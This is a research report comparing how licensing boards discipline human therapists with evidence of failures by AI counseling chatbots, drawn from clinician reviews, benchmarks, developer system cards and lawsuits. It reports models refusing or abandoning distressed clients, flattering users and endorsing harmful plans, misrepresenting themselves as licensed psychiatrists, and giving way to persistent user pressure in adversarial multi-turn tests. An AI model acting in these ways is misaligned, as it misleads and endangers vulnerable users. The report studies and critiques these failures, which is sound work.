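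| APA, 2002: permission to obey the law | Fear of liability | Strong, but the aim was to protect psychologists | Not applicable |
| APA, 2010: permission removed | Scandal | Weak, since the APA and boards did not uphold the complaints | None upheld by 2020, according to Harvey |
| ACA, 2014: no referrals over values | Litigation and changed values | None apparent | Unknown |
| NASW, 2017: technology | New technology | None apparent | Unknown |
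| ACA, 2026 draft: AI | New technology | None apparent | Too early |

The evidence is strongest for technology and scandal as causes of revision, because the associations' own documents and an independent inquiry describe how they led to changes. There is good evidence that litigation contributed to the 2002 changes, and it plausibly contributed to those in 2014. The effect of changed values is harder to isolate, because values also determine whether people regard an event as a scandal. Changed values may explain some less prominent amendments, such as NASW's addition of language on self-care and cultural competence in 2021.

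The idea that client complaints drive revisions has the weakest support. Only the two-year rule fits it well, and the APA's motives in 2002 contradict it. None of these revisions responded to missed courses, licence problems or negligence, which are among the most common reasons for discipline.

The associations may still consider complaints when they revise their codes. If therapists keep breaking a clear rule, the remedy is to enforce it, since rewriting it would achieve little. Codes need new wording when they omit or are ambiguous about something that people have begun to argue over, as with former clients in the 1980s and AI now. The examples here are also the best-known revisions, and minor amendments may follow complaints more closely. Finding out would require comparing an association's complaint files with its drafting minutes.

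It is still not obvious how ordinary bad therapy would prompt a revision to an ethics code. It rarely leads to a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the therapist responsible is unlikely to mention it when commenting on a draft of the code.

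## Failures reported for AI counselors

AI counselors have no disciplinary record because they have no licence for a board to take away. Evidence of their failures comes from clinicians who have read transcripts, tests by researchers and developers, users' accounts, and lawsuits. Clinicians can recognise subtle mistakes but have time to read only a few conversations. Tests can cover thousands of replies, though usually to invented clients. Users and bereaved families can describe real harm, but they can't know how often it happens.

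### What clinicians found in transcripts

The most detailed catalogue of failures comes from Iftikhar and colleagues, who worked with seven peer counselors from an online support service between May 2023 and October 2024. The counselors were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps a client examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They wrote prompts that told language models to run CBT sessions, tested them on themselves in 110 sessions, and met every week to discuss what had gone wrong. The researchers analysed 60 of these discussions, while the sessions themselves stayed private.

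The researchers also took public transcripts of sessions between real clients and human peer counselors and replaced the counselors' replies with ones written by a model. Three licensed psychologists checked 27 of these simulated sessions for ethical breaches. The researchers then listed 15 violations, in five groups, based on what all ten practitioners had said.

| Group | What the model did |
|---|---|
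| Ignoring context | Applied one method rigidly, for example by labelling quite different thoughts "black-and-white thinking" |
| Ignoring context | Gave generic advice that overlooked the client's life, culture or values |
| Poor collaboration | Wrote long replies that turned the session into a lecture |
| Poor collaboration | Imposed solutions instead of helping clients to find their own |
| Poor collaboration | Over-validated harmful beliefs about the client or other people |
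| Poor collaboration | Wrongly suggested that clients were causing their own distress ("gaslighting") |
| Deceptive empathy | Used phrases such as "I understand" |
| Deceptive empathy | Posed as a friend or companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Flagged messages about female abusers, but not similar ones about men |
| Unfair discrimination | Favoured Western values, such as independence from one's family |
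| Unfair discrimination | Treated practices of minority religions as extremism |
| Safety and crisis | Left users to notice and correct its mistakes, which only well-informed users can do |
| Safety and crisis | Handled crises, including suicidal thoughts, coldly or inadequately |
| Safety and crisis | Carried on with problems beyond its competence without referring the client |
| Safety and crisis | Stopped helping when the client raised a distressing subject |

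In one simulated session, the model over-validated a client who felt that she was a burden and that her father's behaviour showed he wished she had never been born. The model acknowledged "a very significant pain", repeated both thoughts back to her, and said this was a heavy burden to bear. The psychologists objected that the model had reinforced her belief when it should have challenged it. One of them thought the client was out of touch with reality and was imagining scenarios. A CBT therapist would typically have helped her test the belief, perhaps by asking what her father had said or done.

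This example is debatable. The model called the belief a feeling and never agreed that the father wished it. Therapists also often repeat a client's words before questioning them. The client's next message came from the original transcript regardless of what the model wrote, so the example doesn't show how she would have reacted to the model's reply.

The example of abandonment is clearer. A client who had talked about being rejected wrote at 3:30 a.m. about feeling lonely and depressed. The model apologised, replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need", and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person. One psychologist called this reply a further rejection and "absolutely unethical", and thought the model should have given the number of the American crisis line, 988, and explained its limits with compassion.

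The study doesn't show how common any of these failures are, because the researchers were identifying kinds of failure and reported no rates. The list covers only the models' failures, so it doesn't show how often human counselors make the same mistakes. A few items are not quite observations of a model. The researchers describe the problem of uninformed users as an "anticipated risk", and they acknowledge that the platform's moderation system, rather than the model, may have flagged the messages about female abusers.

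The models are also old. The peer counselors used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the study is out of date as a measure of what AI counselors can do. The list is still a useful guide to what testers should look for, and several of its items overlap with the reasons boards give for disciplining therapists.

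### Whether "I understand" is deceptive

A psychologist can decide that a model abandoned a distressed client just by reading the transcript, but deciding that "I understand" is a deception also requires a theory of what understanding is. Iftikhar and colleagues did not study anyone whom the phrase had misled or hurt, so this violation is based on a philosophical position rather than an observed harm.

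They give several reasons for the position. They argue that a model deceives the user whenever it refers to itself, because it has no self to refer to, and that real empathy requires a self and consciousness, so a model only imitates its expression. They also cite a well-known argument that a language model produces text without any intention or any picture of the reader's state of mind. Finally, they worry that vulnerable people could form unrealistic expectations, become dependent on the model, and treat it as both a friend and an authority on their mental health.

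The claims about selves and intentions are contestable and can't be settled from transcripts. They also make the rule useless for comparing models, since every model breaks it whenever it writes "I understand", however good its advice. A user who knows the counselor is software may read the phrase as a courtesy, like "Dear" at the top of a letter.

The worry about dependence is different because researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to a warm or a neutral version of the same AI counselor and measuring how much each group came to rely on it. Some of the models' language went well beyond courtesy. One told a client whose mother had died, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." A lonely person might take that literally.

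The practitioners also made conflicting demands. They criticised models for sounding cold when clients mentioned suicide and wanted the refusal at half past three to show "empathy and compassion", but they called human-like warmth an unethical design feature. A model might satisfy both demands by writing "that sounds exhausting", which responds to the client without claiming inner experience. But one peer counselor felt uneasy even about an AI writing "makes sense".

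Falsely claiming to hold a licence is a much simpler kind of deception, because anyone can check the claim and see why it is wrong without a theory of consciousness.

### Knowing the rules and following them

Other researchers have tested many models on the same set of tasks, called a benchmark. Benchmarks produce the rates that the transcript study lacks, but the rates depend heavily on the tasks.

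A model can score well on a test about a counseling technique and still help people use it unethically. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025) tested five models on motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Its founders have said that using it to sell products is unethical. GPT-4o scored 95% on a test of knowledge about the technique. Yet all five models explained how to use it to sell ordinary goods, such as diamonds or books, every time they were asked. They were more careful about alcohol and tobacco, and GPT-4 refused all of those requests. The models are now out of date, and the study is only indirect evidence about counseling because the requests came from an imaginary salesperson rather than a client.

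*PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested both knowledge and behaviour, using 392 principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. Fourteen models answered 1,377 multiple-choice questions about the principles and then responded to 2,612 open-ended requests. Some requests came from imaginary clients, and others from practitioners or third parties such as parents. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the open-ended answers. An answer counted as ethical only if it was of adequate quality and avoided eight kinds of breach, including disclosing private information, working beyond one's competence and claiming false credentials.

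The medical model Meditron3-14B scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 81%. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-14B did best on the open-ended requests, with 85% of its answers judged ethical. SQPsychLLM-8B, which its developers had trained on dialogues between therapists and clients, came last on both, at about 10%. Bad writing explains much of this, since more than half of its open-ended answers failed the quality check. But only a fifth of the answers that passed were judged ethical.

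Four of the five models trained specifically for mental health gave fewer ethical answers to the open-ended requests than the general-purpose models they were built on. Crispers-14B, for example, scored 65%, while its base model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 85%. Shen and colleagues suggest that narrow training can weaken the effects of a model's earlier safety training. An app advertised as "trained on real therapy sessions" may therefore give less ethical answers than one that uses a general-purpose model.

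Some of the breaches were basic. SQPsychLLM-8B and Llama2-13B misrepresented their credentials in about 1,000 answers, for example by writing as if they were psychiatrists. Many models also referred to American institutions although every prompt specified Australia, and an American phone number is of little use to an Australian in crisis.

Refusing to help did not make a model more ethical either. Qwen2.5-14B refused 18% of the open-ended requests and Med42-Llama-8B refused almost a third, but only 37% of Med42-Llama-8B's answers were ethical. A benchmark that rewards refusals would have given credit for the reply that the psychologist called absolutely unethical.

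Newer general-purpose models did better in this test. Llama2-13B, released in 2023, answered 49% of the open-ended requests ethically. Llama3-8B, a smaller model released a year later, answered 60% ethically, and two Qwen models from later in 2024 scored 68% and 85%. But the researchers tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results don't apply to the far larger models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

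They also relied on AI at almost every stage. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the questions and screened each other's work, and human experts scored a sample of only 20. If the models that wrote the questions and the model that graded the answers made the same mistake, the benchmark would probably miss it.

### Crises and bad plans

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six models built for mental health or medicine. It grouped many existing tests under eight headings, including crisis handling, privacy, ethics and sycophancy. Some tasks had a correct answer, and GPT-4.1 graded most of the others.

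The sycophancy results are the most worrying. In one test, users described a plan that was irresponsible or likely to hurt themselves or someone close to them, and the researchers counted how often each model declined to endorse it. About half of the 12 models declined less than half the time. The mental health model Simpsybot declined least often, at 35.4%, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 36.0%. This form of over-validation is easy to count, and it is stronger evidence against the models than the example of the client and her father, because endorsing a harmful plan is plainly different from acknowledging a feeling.

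The general-purpose models handled crises better than the specialised ones. GPT-5.1 was best at judging how serious a suicide risk was and at deciding when a conversation needed urgent outside help. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was best at identifying the type of crisis. Most models often classified violent thoughts as no crisis. Therapists make this mistake too, as in the insurance case of the counselor who cleared a client to return to work shortly before a murder and suicide.

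Most models chose the right option in 60% to 75% of written ethical dilemmas. Simpsybot scored fairly well overall, at 73.6%, but its reasoning about doing good and avoiding harm was the worst of all the models.

In another test, which may be more relevant to real clients than the dilemmas are, the researchers added errors and other noise to users' messages and asked the models for emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell from 4.59 to 1.92 out of 5 as the noise increased, the steepest drop of any model. People who are drunk, panicking or crying often don't type carefully, so a model tested only on tidy messages could do much worse with the people who most need support.

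GPT-5.1 ranked first in several of the eight areas, including mental health knowledge, fairness and awareness of privacy. Newer models did not lead in every area, however, and no model was strong in all eight.

### What happens under pressure

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps to a rule when the user keeps asking after a refusal. The researchers wrote 106 principles based on Chinese laws and professional codes, and built 1,058 scenarios in Chinese around them. In one illustration, a user asks to be told whether to end a relationship. The model at first helps the user think it through, as the code requires, but recommends a break-up after more pleading.

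A second model, Qwen3-32B, played the user and judged the replies. It could choose from ten kinds of pressure, such as claiming urgency, offering to keep a secret, or describing the counselor as the only one the user trusts. Before each message, a search program tried up to 20 simulated exchanges and favoured the approaches most likely to produce a breach. Each conversation ended at the first breach or after 15 replies.

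| Model | Breach in the first reply | Breach within 15 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| SoulChat (mental health) | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1% | 81.4% |
| ChatCounselor (mental health) | 66.7% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5, the newest model, was easily the best, breaching a principle in the first reply about half as often as GPT-4.1, which was released a year earlier. The two specialised models again did poorly, and ChatCounselor was the worst by a wide margin. All nine models looked much safer after one reply than after 15, so a benchmark that stops at the first reply will miss most of the breaches found here.

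When the seven models with public weights gave in, they most often switched abruptly from refusing to fully complying, though in some conversations they gave in gradually. The most frequent sequences of pressure all included building up from a small request to a larger one, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the breaches.

These figures overstate the rates an ordinary user would see, because most clients don't use a search program to find what will make their counselor fail. When the simulated user chose its tactics at random, Qwen3-32B's breach rate fell from 56% to 31%. But a desperate person can be very persistent, and 15 replies is not a long conversation.

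The judge also made mistakes. Two experts checked 100 conversations, and the published accuracy figures imply that they found no breach in 35, six of which the judge had wrongly flagged. If the judge made errors at the same rate with GPT-5.5, that model's true breach rate would be closer to 20% than 31%. This is a rough correction from a small sample, but false alarms inflate the breach rates of the best models most, because those models have more breach-free conversations that the judge can wrongly flag.

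The models had the most trouble with consent, service arrangements and crisis management. They had less trouble with confidentiality and professional boundaries, the areas where human codes tend to be most explicit. Wang and colleagues suggest that explicit limits are easier for models to follow than duties that depend on the situation.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, a report on safety and capability tests, with each major model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added two tests directly relevant to counseling to the company's existing tests for self-harm. One covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In all of these tests, a grading model checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies.

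According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, automated evaluations found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. Human experts found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable responses from the update than from the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons start from different models, so they need not agree, but the experts' figure is a reason not to take the automated one at face value.

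Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% on mental health and 94.5% on emotional reliance, compared with 94% and 98.6% for the October model. In 2026 the company began reporting tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its replies. The table gives the share of replies that complied with policy, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers models released in August.

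| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Sol, the model that replaced GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, broke policy in 9.9% of its replies about self-harm, up from 3.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says this increase is statistically significant and that Sol's other results were comparable to GPT-5.5's. At Sol's rate, a difficult conversation about self-harm with ten replies from the model would contain about one that broke policy.

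OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate the discrepancy. Both results could be right, because the company designs the simulated users to be adversarial and builds the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly. But serious self-harm conversations are rare, and a live trial could easily be too small to detect a change in how the model handles them.

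The next major model seems to have reversed part of the earlier decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports significant gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where a user's intention to harm themselves or someone else emerges only gradually. Astra also did better than Sol in all six tests of safety for users under 18, including those on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

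Anthropic's results have also gone up and down. Its *Protecting well-being of users* describes tests with invented messages about suicide and self-harm. Some show a person in clear danger, some are harmless, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and some are ambiguous. The company runs these tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to see how the model behaves by itself.

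Anthropic reported that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026. It largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai. Counseling apps that other companies build on these models have their own system prompts, so they would not automatically have received the fix. Anthropic described the safety results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with Mythos 5, and again found that the instructions on claude.ai helped. It found that Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8, but that its replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce the harm of something a user was already doing.

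Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accuses Anthropic of quietly reporting a decline in the models' performance on self-harm beneath a reassuring headline. The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic does begin by saying that the models perform similarly to earlier ones, but it mentions the decline two sentences later, in the card's summary.

A more basic problem is that the developers write the policies, choose the test cases and decide which results to publish. Their scores mostly show how often a model gives an unsafe reply or refuses a harmless request. A model could do well on both measures while lecturing clients, ignoring their culture and offering the same CBT exercise for every problem. So a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could score high and still commit many of the 15 violations that the practitioners found.

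### Users' accounts and lawsuits

Users' accounts can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back. Futurism reported that many of them were deeply attached to the model. The protest is good evidence that people form strong attachments to chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the attachment hurt them, and some may have been lonelier without it.

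Accounts of harm can also get a service withdrawn quickly. Iftikhar and colleagues note that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot in 2023, then suspended the chatbot within days because it had encouraged unhealthy eating. Such an obvious failure is likely to come to light, but a user has no reason to complain about a model that has gently confirmed their false belief for months. Many clients of bad therapists never complain either.

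OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure gives a rough idea of how many people depend on the model responding well. It does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, because some people in any large group of users will be psychotic or manic.

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. Futurism counted nearly a dozen over GPT-4o. The plaintiffs claim that its sycophancy drew users into delusions, mania and suicidal thinking, and that some of those users died. Like a complaint to a licensing board, a lawsuit is an accusation, not a finding. Plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and many people who die by suicide were ill or in distress long before.

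Lawsuits can still provide evidence that benchmarks can't. A court may see months of real messages between one person and one model, whereas even the Chinese benchmark stopped after 15 replies. The conversation also leaves a complete written record, unlike most therapy sessions. But plaintiffs sue over the worst outcomes, so even a full set of court files would not show how many similar conversations ended without harm, or how many people a chatbot talked out of suicide.

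## The two records compared

Most of the failures practitioners found in AI counselors would break a rule in the APA's code if a psychologist committed them. But few resemble what licensing boards usually discipline people for, and several of the most common reasons for discipline make little sense when the counselor is software.

### Matching AI failures to board categories

The table covers the 15 violations that Iftikhar and colleagues listed, plus false claims to a licence. The standards are the ones they cite for each group of violations, except 3.05 (multiple relationships), which fits a counselor posing as a friend better than any standard they cite. The figures for psychologists are the ASPPB's totals since 1974, out of 7,730 actions. Those for counselors come from Ahia and Boccone's count of 999 violations.

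| Failure of the AI counselor | APA standard | Nearest reason boards give | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandling a crisis | 2.01 (competence) | Negligence: 879 psychologists' actions | Often disciplined |
| Posing as a friend | 3.05 (multiple relationships) | Non-sexual dual relationships: 721 psychologists' actions | Often disciplined |
| Claiming a licence it does not have | Licensing law | Practising without a proper licence: 71 counselors' violations | Often disciplined |
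| Working beyond its competence | 2.01 | Exceeding competence: 7 counselors' violations; incompetence: 408 psychologists' actions | Rule, but little discipline of counselors |
| Abandoning the client | 2.01 | No separate count | Rule, but little sign of discipline |
| Over-validating harmful beliefs | 3.04 (avoiding harm) | Substandard care: 340 psychologists' actions at most | Rule, but little sign of discipline |
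| Wrongly blaming clients for their distress | 3.04 | Substandard care, as above | Rule, but little sign of discipline |
| Applying one method rigidly, or ignoring the client's life | 2.04 (basis for judgements) | Substandard care, as above | Rule, but little sign of discipline |
| Gender, cultural or religious bias | 3.01 (unfair discrimination) | Not among the ten commonest reasons | Rule, but little sign of discipline |
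| Overlong replies | 3.08 (exploitation), doubtfully | None | No clear counterpart |
| Imposing solutions | 3.08, doubtfully | None | No clear counterpart |
| Simulated empathy ("I understand") | None cited | None | No clear counterpart |
| Relying on users to catch its mistakes | 2.01, doubtfully | None | No clear counterpart |

Of the 15 violations, two match reasons boards often give for discipline, nine break a rule boards seem to enforce rarely, and four have no real counterpart.

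Crisis mishandling fits well under negligence, but the ASPPB does not report how many of its 879 negligence cases involved suicide, and some probably concerned custody reports or psychological tests. The match shows only that boards already have a charge they can bring against a therapist who ignores a suicide threat.

Working beyond one's competence is the hardest violation to place in the table. Boards almost never cited it against counselors, but they cited "incompetence" in 5.3% of actions against psychologists. A psychologist can be incompetent at ordinary therapy, though, without taking on a case that called for a specialist. If most of the 408 cases involved ordinary therapy, the violation belongs where the table puts it. Otherwise, boards discipline psychologists for it fairly often.

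The rule on abandonment is clear that a psychologist who cannot help a client is supposed to prepare the client for the end of therapy and make any referrals needed. But most board members in Kincaid and colleagues' survey wanted only a private caution for the social worker who left without telling a support group. They might be harsher on someone who abandoned a client who had just mentioned self-harm.

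A board could treat over-validation only as substandard care, and an expert would have to testify that a competent therapist would have challenged the client's belief. The therapist's notes are unlikely to help, since a therapist who agreed with a client's delusion probably didn't recognise it as one.

Discrimination may be more common in the records than it looks, because it could be among the many smaller categories that the ASPPB does not break down.

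The standard on exploitation, which forbids psychologists to exploit people over whom they have authority, is a poor fit for overlong replies. Iftikhar and colleagues apply it to the imbalance of power when a model does most of the talking. A human therapist who talked too much would be annoying and perhaps ineffective, but a board would be unlikely to call this exploitation. For simulated empathy, they cite no numbered standard, only the work of an APA task force on the therapeutic relationship. In the research they discuss, the danger is too little empathy. A board has no rule it could enforce against a bored therapist who says "I understand."

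### Human misconduct when the counselor is software

Therapists can commit sexual misconduct without touching a client, and boards have disciplined counselors over sexual texts and explicit online sessions. A therapist could therefore lose their licence for doing what a model does when it engages in sexual role-play with a user who is also asking it for help with depression. Unlike a therapist, the model has no desires to satisfy by exploiting the client, although its developer may profit if the user keeps paying. The user could still be ashamed, confused or more dependent afterwards. General chatbots complicate the comparison because an adult might use one for erotic fiction one day and ask it about panic attacks the next, and a human therapist could not take on both roles.

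A company's interest in keeping users engaged is the closest equivalent to a dual relationship. A therapist who employs a client has two interests in the same person, and so does a company that offers emotional support and earns more when people use its product longer. Iftikhar and colleagues quote the marketing slogan "the AI companion who cares", which promises a friend as well as a service. Therapists in private practice also lose income when a client gets better and leaves, but their hours are limited and they often have a waiting list. A company can serve any number of users at once, so it doesn't need one to leave to make room for another. This gives it a motive to keep users, but doesn't show that any company has acted on that motive. Boards cited conflicts of interest, which the ASPPB counts separately from dual relationships, in 12 actions in 2021 and seven in 2023.

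The most common violation among counselors, missing required courses, doesn't apply to a model. But a model can still be out of date and, for example, recommend a helpline that has closed. Its outdated knowledge affects everyone who uses it until the developer updates it, rather than just one psychologist's clients.

A model has no licence that could lapse, but it can be falsely presented as licensed. Character.AI's Therapist persona, which was presented as a licensed counselor, had taken part in more than 40.1 million conversations. US therapists who work remotely need valid credentials in both their own state and the client's, so even a genuine licence from one state would not have covered all of the persona's users.

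Criminal convictions have no direct equivalent for AI counselors, because a court cannot convict a model. A psychologist's conviction bears on their fitness to practise, but a developer's conviction for tax fraud would be weak evidence of how well its model counsels grieving people.

Software also can't be impaired by alcohol, drugs or grief, as therapists can. Boards cited substance abuse in ten actions against psychologists in 2023 and five in 2025. The closest equivalent in a model is a drop in quality that users can't anticipate, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's poor replies to messages full of typos, or the decline in OpenAI's self-harm results from one model to the next. Colleagues may notice that a therapist smells of alcohol, but users may not know that an update has changed their app.

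Some therapists keep poor records, but a chatbot company may store every word of a conversation. Complete records help anyone investigating misconduct but create a much greater risk to confidentiality. A therapist's notes usually summarise a session, whereas a transcript contains exactly what the client said about an affair or a crime. Breaches of confidentiality appeared in 11 disciplinary actions against psychologists in 2022, and a single leak from a company could expose more clients than those psychologists had ever treated.

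### Why neither list gives a rate

The two lists were compiled differently, so we can't conclude from them that humans tend to commit sexual misconduct and models tend to lecture. The disciplinary record includes only what somebody reported and a board could prove or settle. For the AI list, psychologists read every simulated session they received and wrote down whatever they thought was wrong.

Suppose 100 human counselors hold 1,000 sessions in a month. Experts read transcripts of 50 sessions, chosen at random, and notice every fault. The board waits for complaints and checks all 100 counselors' course certificates. Clients complain about five of the sessions in which a counselor mishandled talk of suicide, but the board can prove only one case. Counselors make sexual advances to two clients, one of whom complains and has kept the messages.

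| What the counselors did (invented figures) | True number | On the experts' list | On the board's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked too much | 400 sessions | 20 | 0 |
| Left a harmful belief unchallenged | 100 sessions | 5 | 0 |
| Mishandled talk of suicide | 20 sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Made a sexual advance | 2 sessions | 0 | 1 |
| Missed a required course | 10 counselors | 0 | 10 |

The experts' figures are what they would find on average. They would have only about a one in ten chance of reading either of the sessions with a sexual advance, and they couldn't learn about a missed course from any transcript. They would report that these 100 counselors talk too much and are too agreeable, while the board would report that the same counselors neglect their education and occasionally proposition a client.

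The experts and the boards differ in other ways too. The psychologists who reviewed the AI sessions were looking for ethical violations, and people find more faults when they look for them. They also saw only text conversations on one platform. To find out whether models or human therapists commit a particular fault more often, the same experts would have to read both kinds of session without knowing which was which.

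### Human and AI sessions on the same scale

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) came close to this design. Three licensed psychologists judged both the 27 simulated sessions, in which GPT-4 wrote the counselor's replies, and the original sessions led by human peer counselors, without being told which were which. The list of 15 violations was based partly on the same simulated sessions but lacks a human comparison, which this study provides.

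The psychologists used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), the usual measure of skill in CBT. It has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, and a total of 40 out of 66 counts as competent. The items cover skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the client and guiding the client towards new conclusions. None covers sex with clients, fraud or confidentiality, so a therapist could score very well and still deserve to lose their licence.

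This table condenses the findings. The last column is based on the researchers' descriptions, because they chose not to report the scores.

| Skill | Human peer counselors | GPT-4 | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | Sometimes neglected it | Set a clear one | GPT-4 |
| Pacing | Wandered off topic | Stayed on topic but rushed | Neither |
| Understanding | Picked up implicit cues | Treated all disclosures as equally important | Humans |
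| Collaboration | Gave the client an active role | Told the client what to do | Humans |
| Guided discovery | Used questions to help clients reach their own conclusions | Lectured and imposed solutions | Humans |
| Choosing thoughts to work on | Good, but sometimes tackled too many | Good, but sometimes stayed on the surface | Neither |
| Adapting CBT to the client | Did so inconsistently | Applied it inflexibly | Humans |
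| Problems beyond their training | Carried on without a referral | Broke off abruptly | Neither |

Both GPT-4 and the peer counselors over-validated clients, but GPT-4 did so much more often. The peer counselors also made mistakes that would not appear on a list of AI failures. One took a break to feed a neighbour's dog, and another treated a client's struggle with self-harm as a common response to stress. The researchers concluded that the peer counselors were moderately effective and GPT-4 less so.

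The peer counselors had only 25 to 40 hours of training, so the study doesn't compare GPT-4 with licensed therapists. Its design also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the clients had written their messages to a human and could not answer new questions from the model. In one session, a client said that training would take three years longer than expected, and the human replied "Oh wow... 3 years??", which led the client to explain. GPT-4 didn't ask, so the researchers left the explanation out of its session. They argue that they were judging what the counselor did, such as whether it asked what the client would find helpful, which is a fair answer for some items. But they withheld the CTRS scores because a real client might have responded differently to the model.

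The original sessions, GPT-4's versions and the psychologists' feedback have been published, so other researchers could give the same clients' messages to a current model, though the clients still couldn't answer its questions.

In newer studies, people talk to the model live. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which Herbener and colleagues gave 65 university students with mild or moderate distress a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts, and the researchers compared the scores with those from 18 earlier studies that rated human practitioners on the same scale. The chatbot averaged 38.1 and the humans 40.3. The chatbot reached the threshold of 40 in only 30 of its sessions, and Herbener was surprised that its performance varied so much.

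The result depends heavily on which humans the chatbot is compared with. According to the study's preprint, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations below the human average overall. It did not differ significantly from the humans in the six best studies, and it scored about half a standard deviation above those in five medium-quality studies. The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and the human scores came from different raters and clients.

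The chatbot's strengths were almost the reverse of GPT-4's. It did better than humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on the specific techniques of CBT. One possible reason is that the studies compared the models with different groups of people. Peer counselors who like to chat are easier to outperform on structure than professionals in a research trial. Both studies, though, found the models weak at guided discovery and at adapting the treatment to the individual, so we can be more confident in these weaknesses than in any overall score.

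The result most favourable to AI comes from a company, Limbic, in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 227 people to live sessions with an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's clinical reasoning software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts blind on the CTRS. Limbic reports that models with its software beat the therapists on every skill assessed, including empathy and avoiding harm, and scored 43% higher than the ordinary models. Participants rated Limbic's system and the therapists about equally.

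This design is stronger than either of the other two because the sessions were live, the raters were blind and the therapists were licensed. But Limbic has a commercial interest in the result. It also reports that 52% of the real-world users with the most exposure to its software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. That is much weaker evidence, because the people who used it most may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with.

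In an older comparison, by contrast, the human was rated higher. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a study by Acevedo and colleagues in which a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with the same role-playing patient. Of the 75 mental health professionals and trainees who read the transcripts, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skillful and 16% gave ChatGPT a similar rating. The model is long obsolete, and all 75 raters judged the same two sessions.

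### Single replies and who grades them

Models do better when experts grade one reply at a time. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 against eight trainee psychotherapists. Two experts rated the models' replies 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and the trainees' 3.14. After the trainees attended a workshop and studied for five weeks, they scored 3.64, compared with the models' 4.35. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists preferred ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to other therapists' answers on all six qualities they rated.

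A newer model outscored a human therapist by a wider margin. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts gave GPT-5.2's replies 5.30 overall and the therapist's replies to the same clients 3.52. The gap was widest for collaboration, where GPT-4 had done badly over whole sessions. A language model also graded the replies. It ranked them in the same order as the experts but gave GPT-5.2 a near-perfect 6.65, so absolute scores from AI graders, including those in many benchmarks, may well be inflated.

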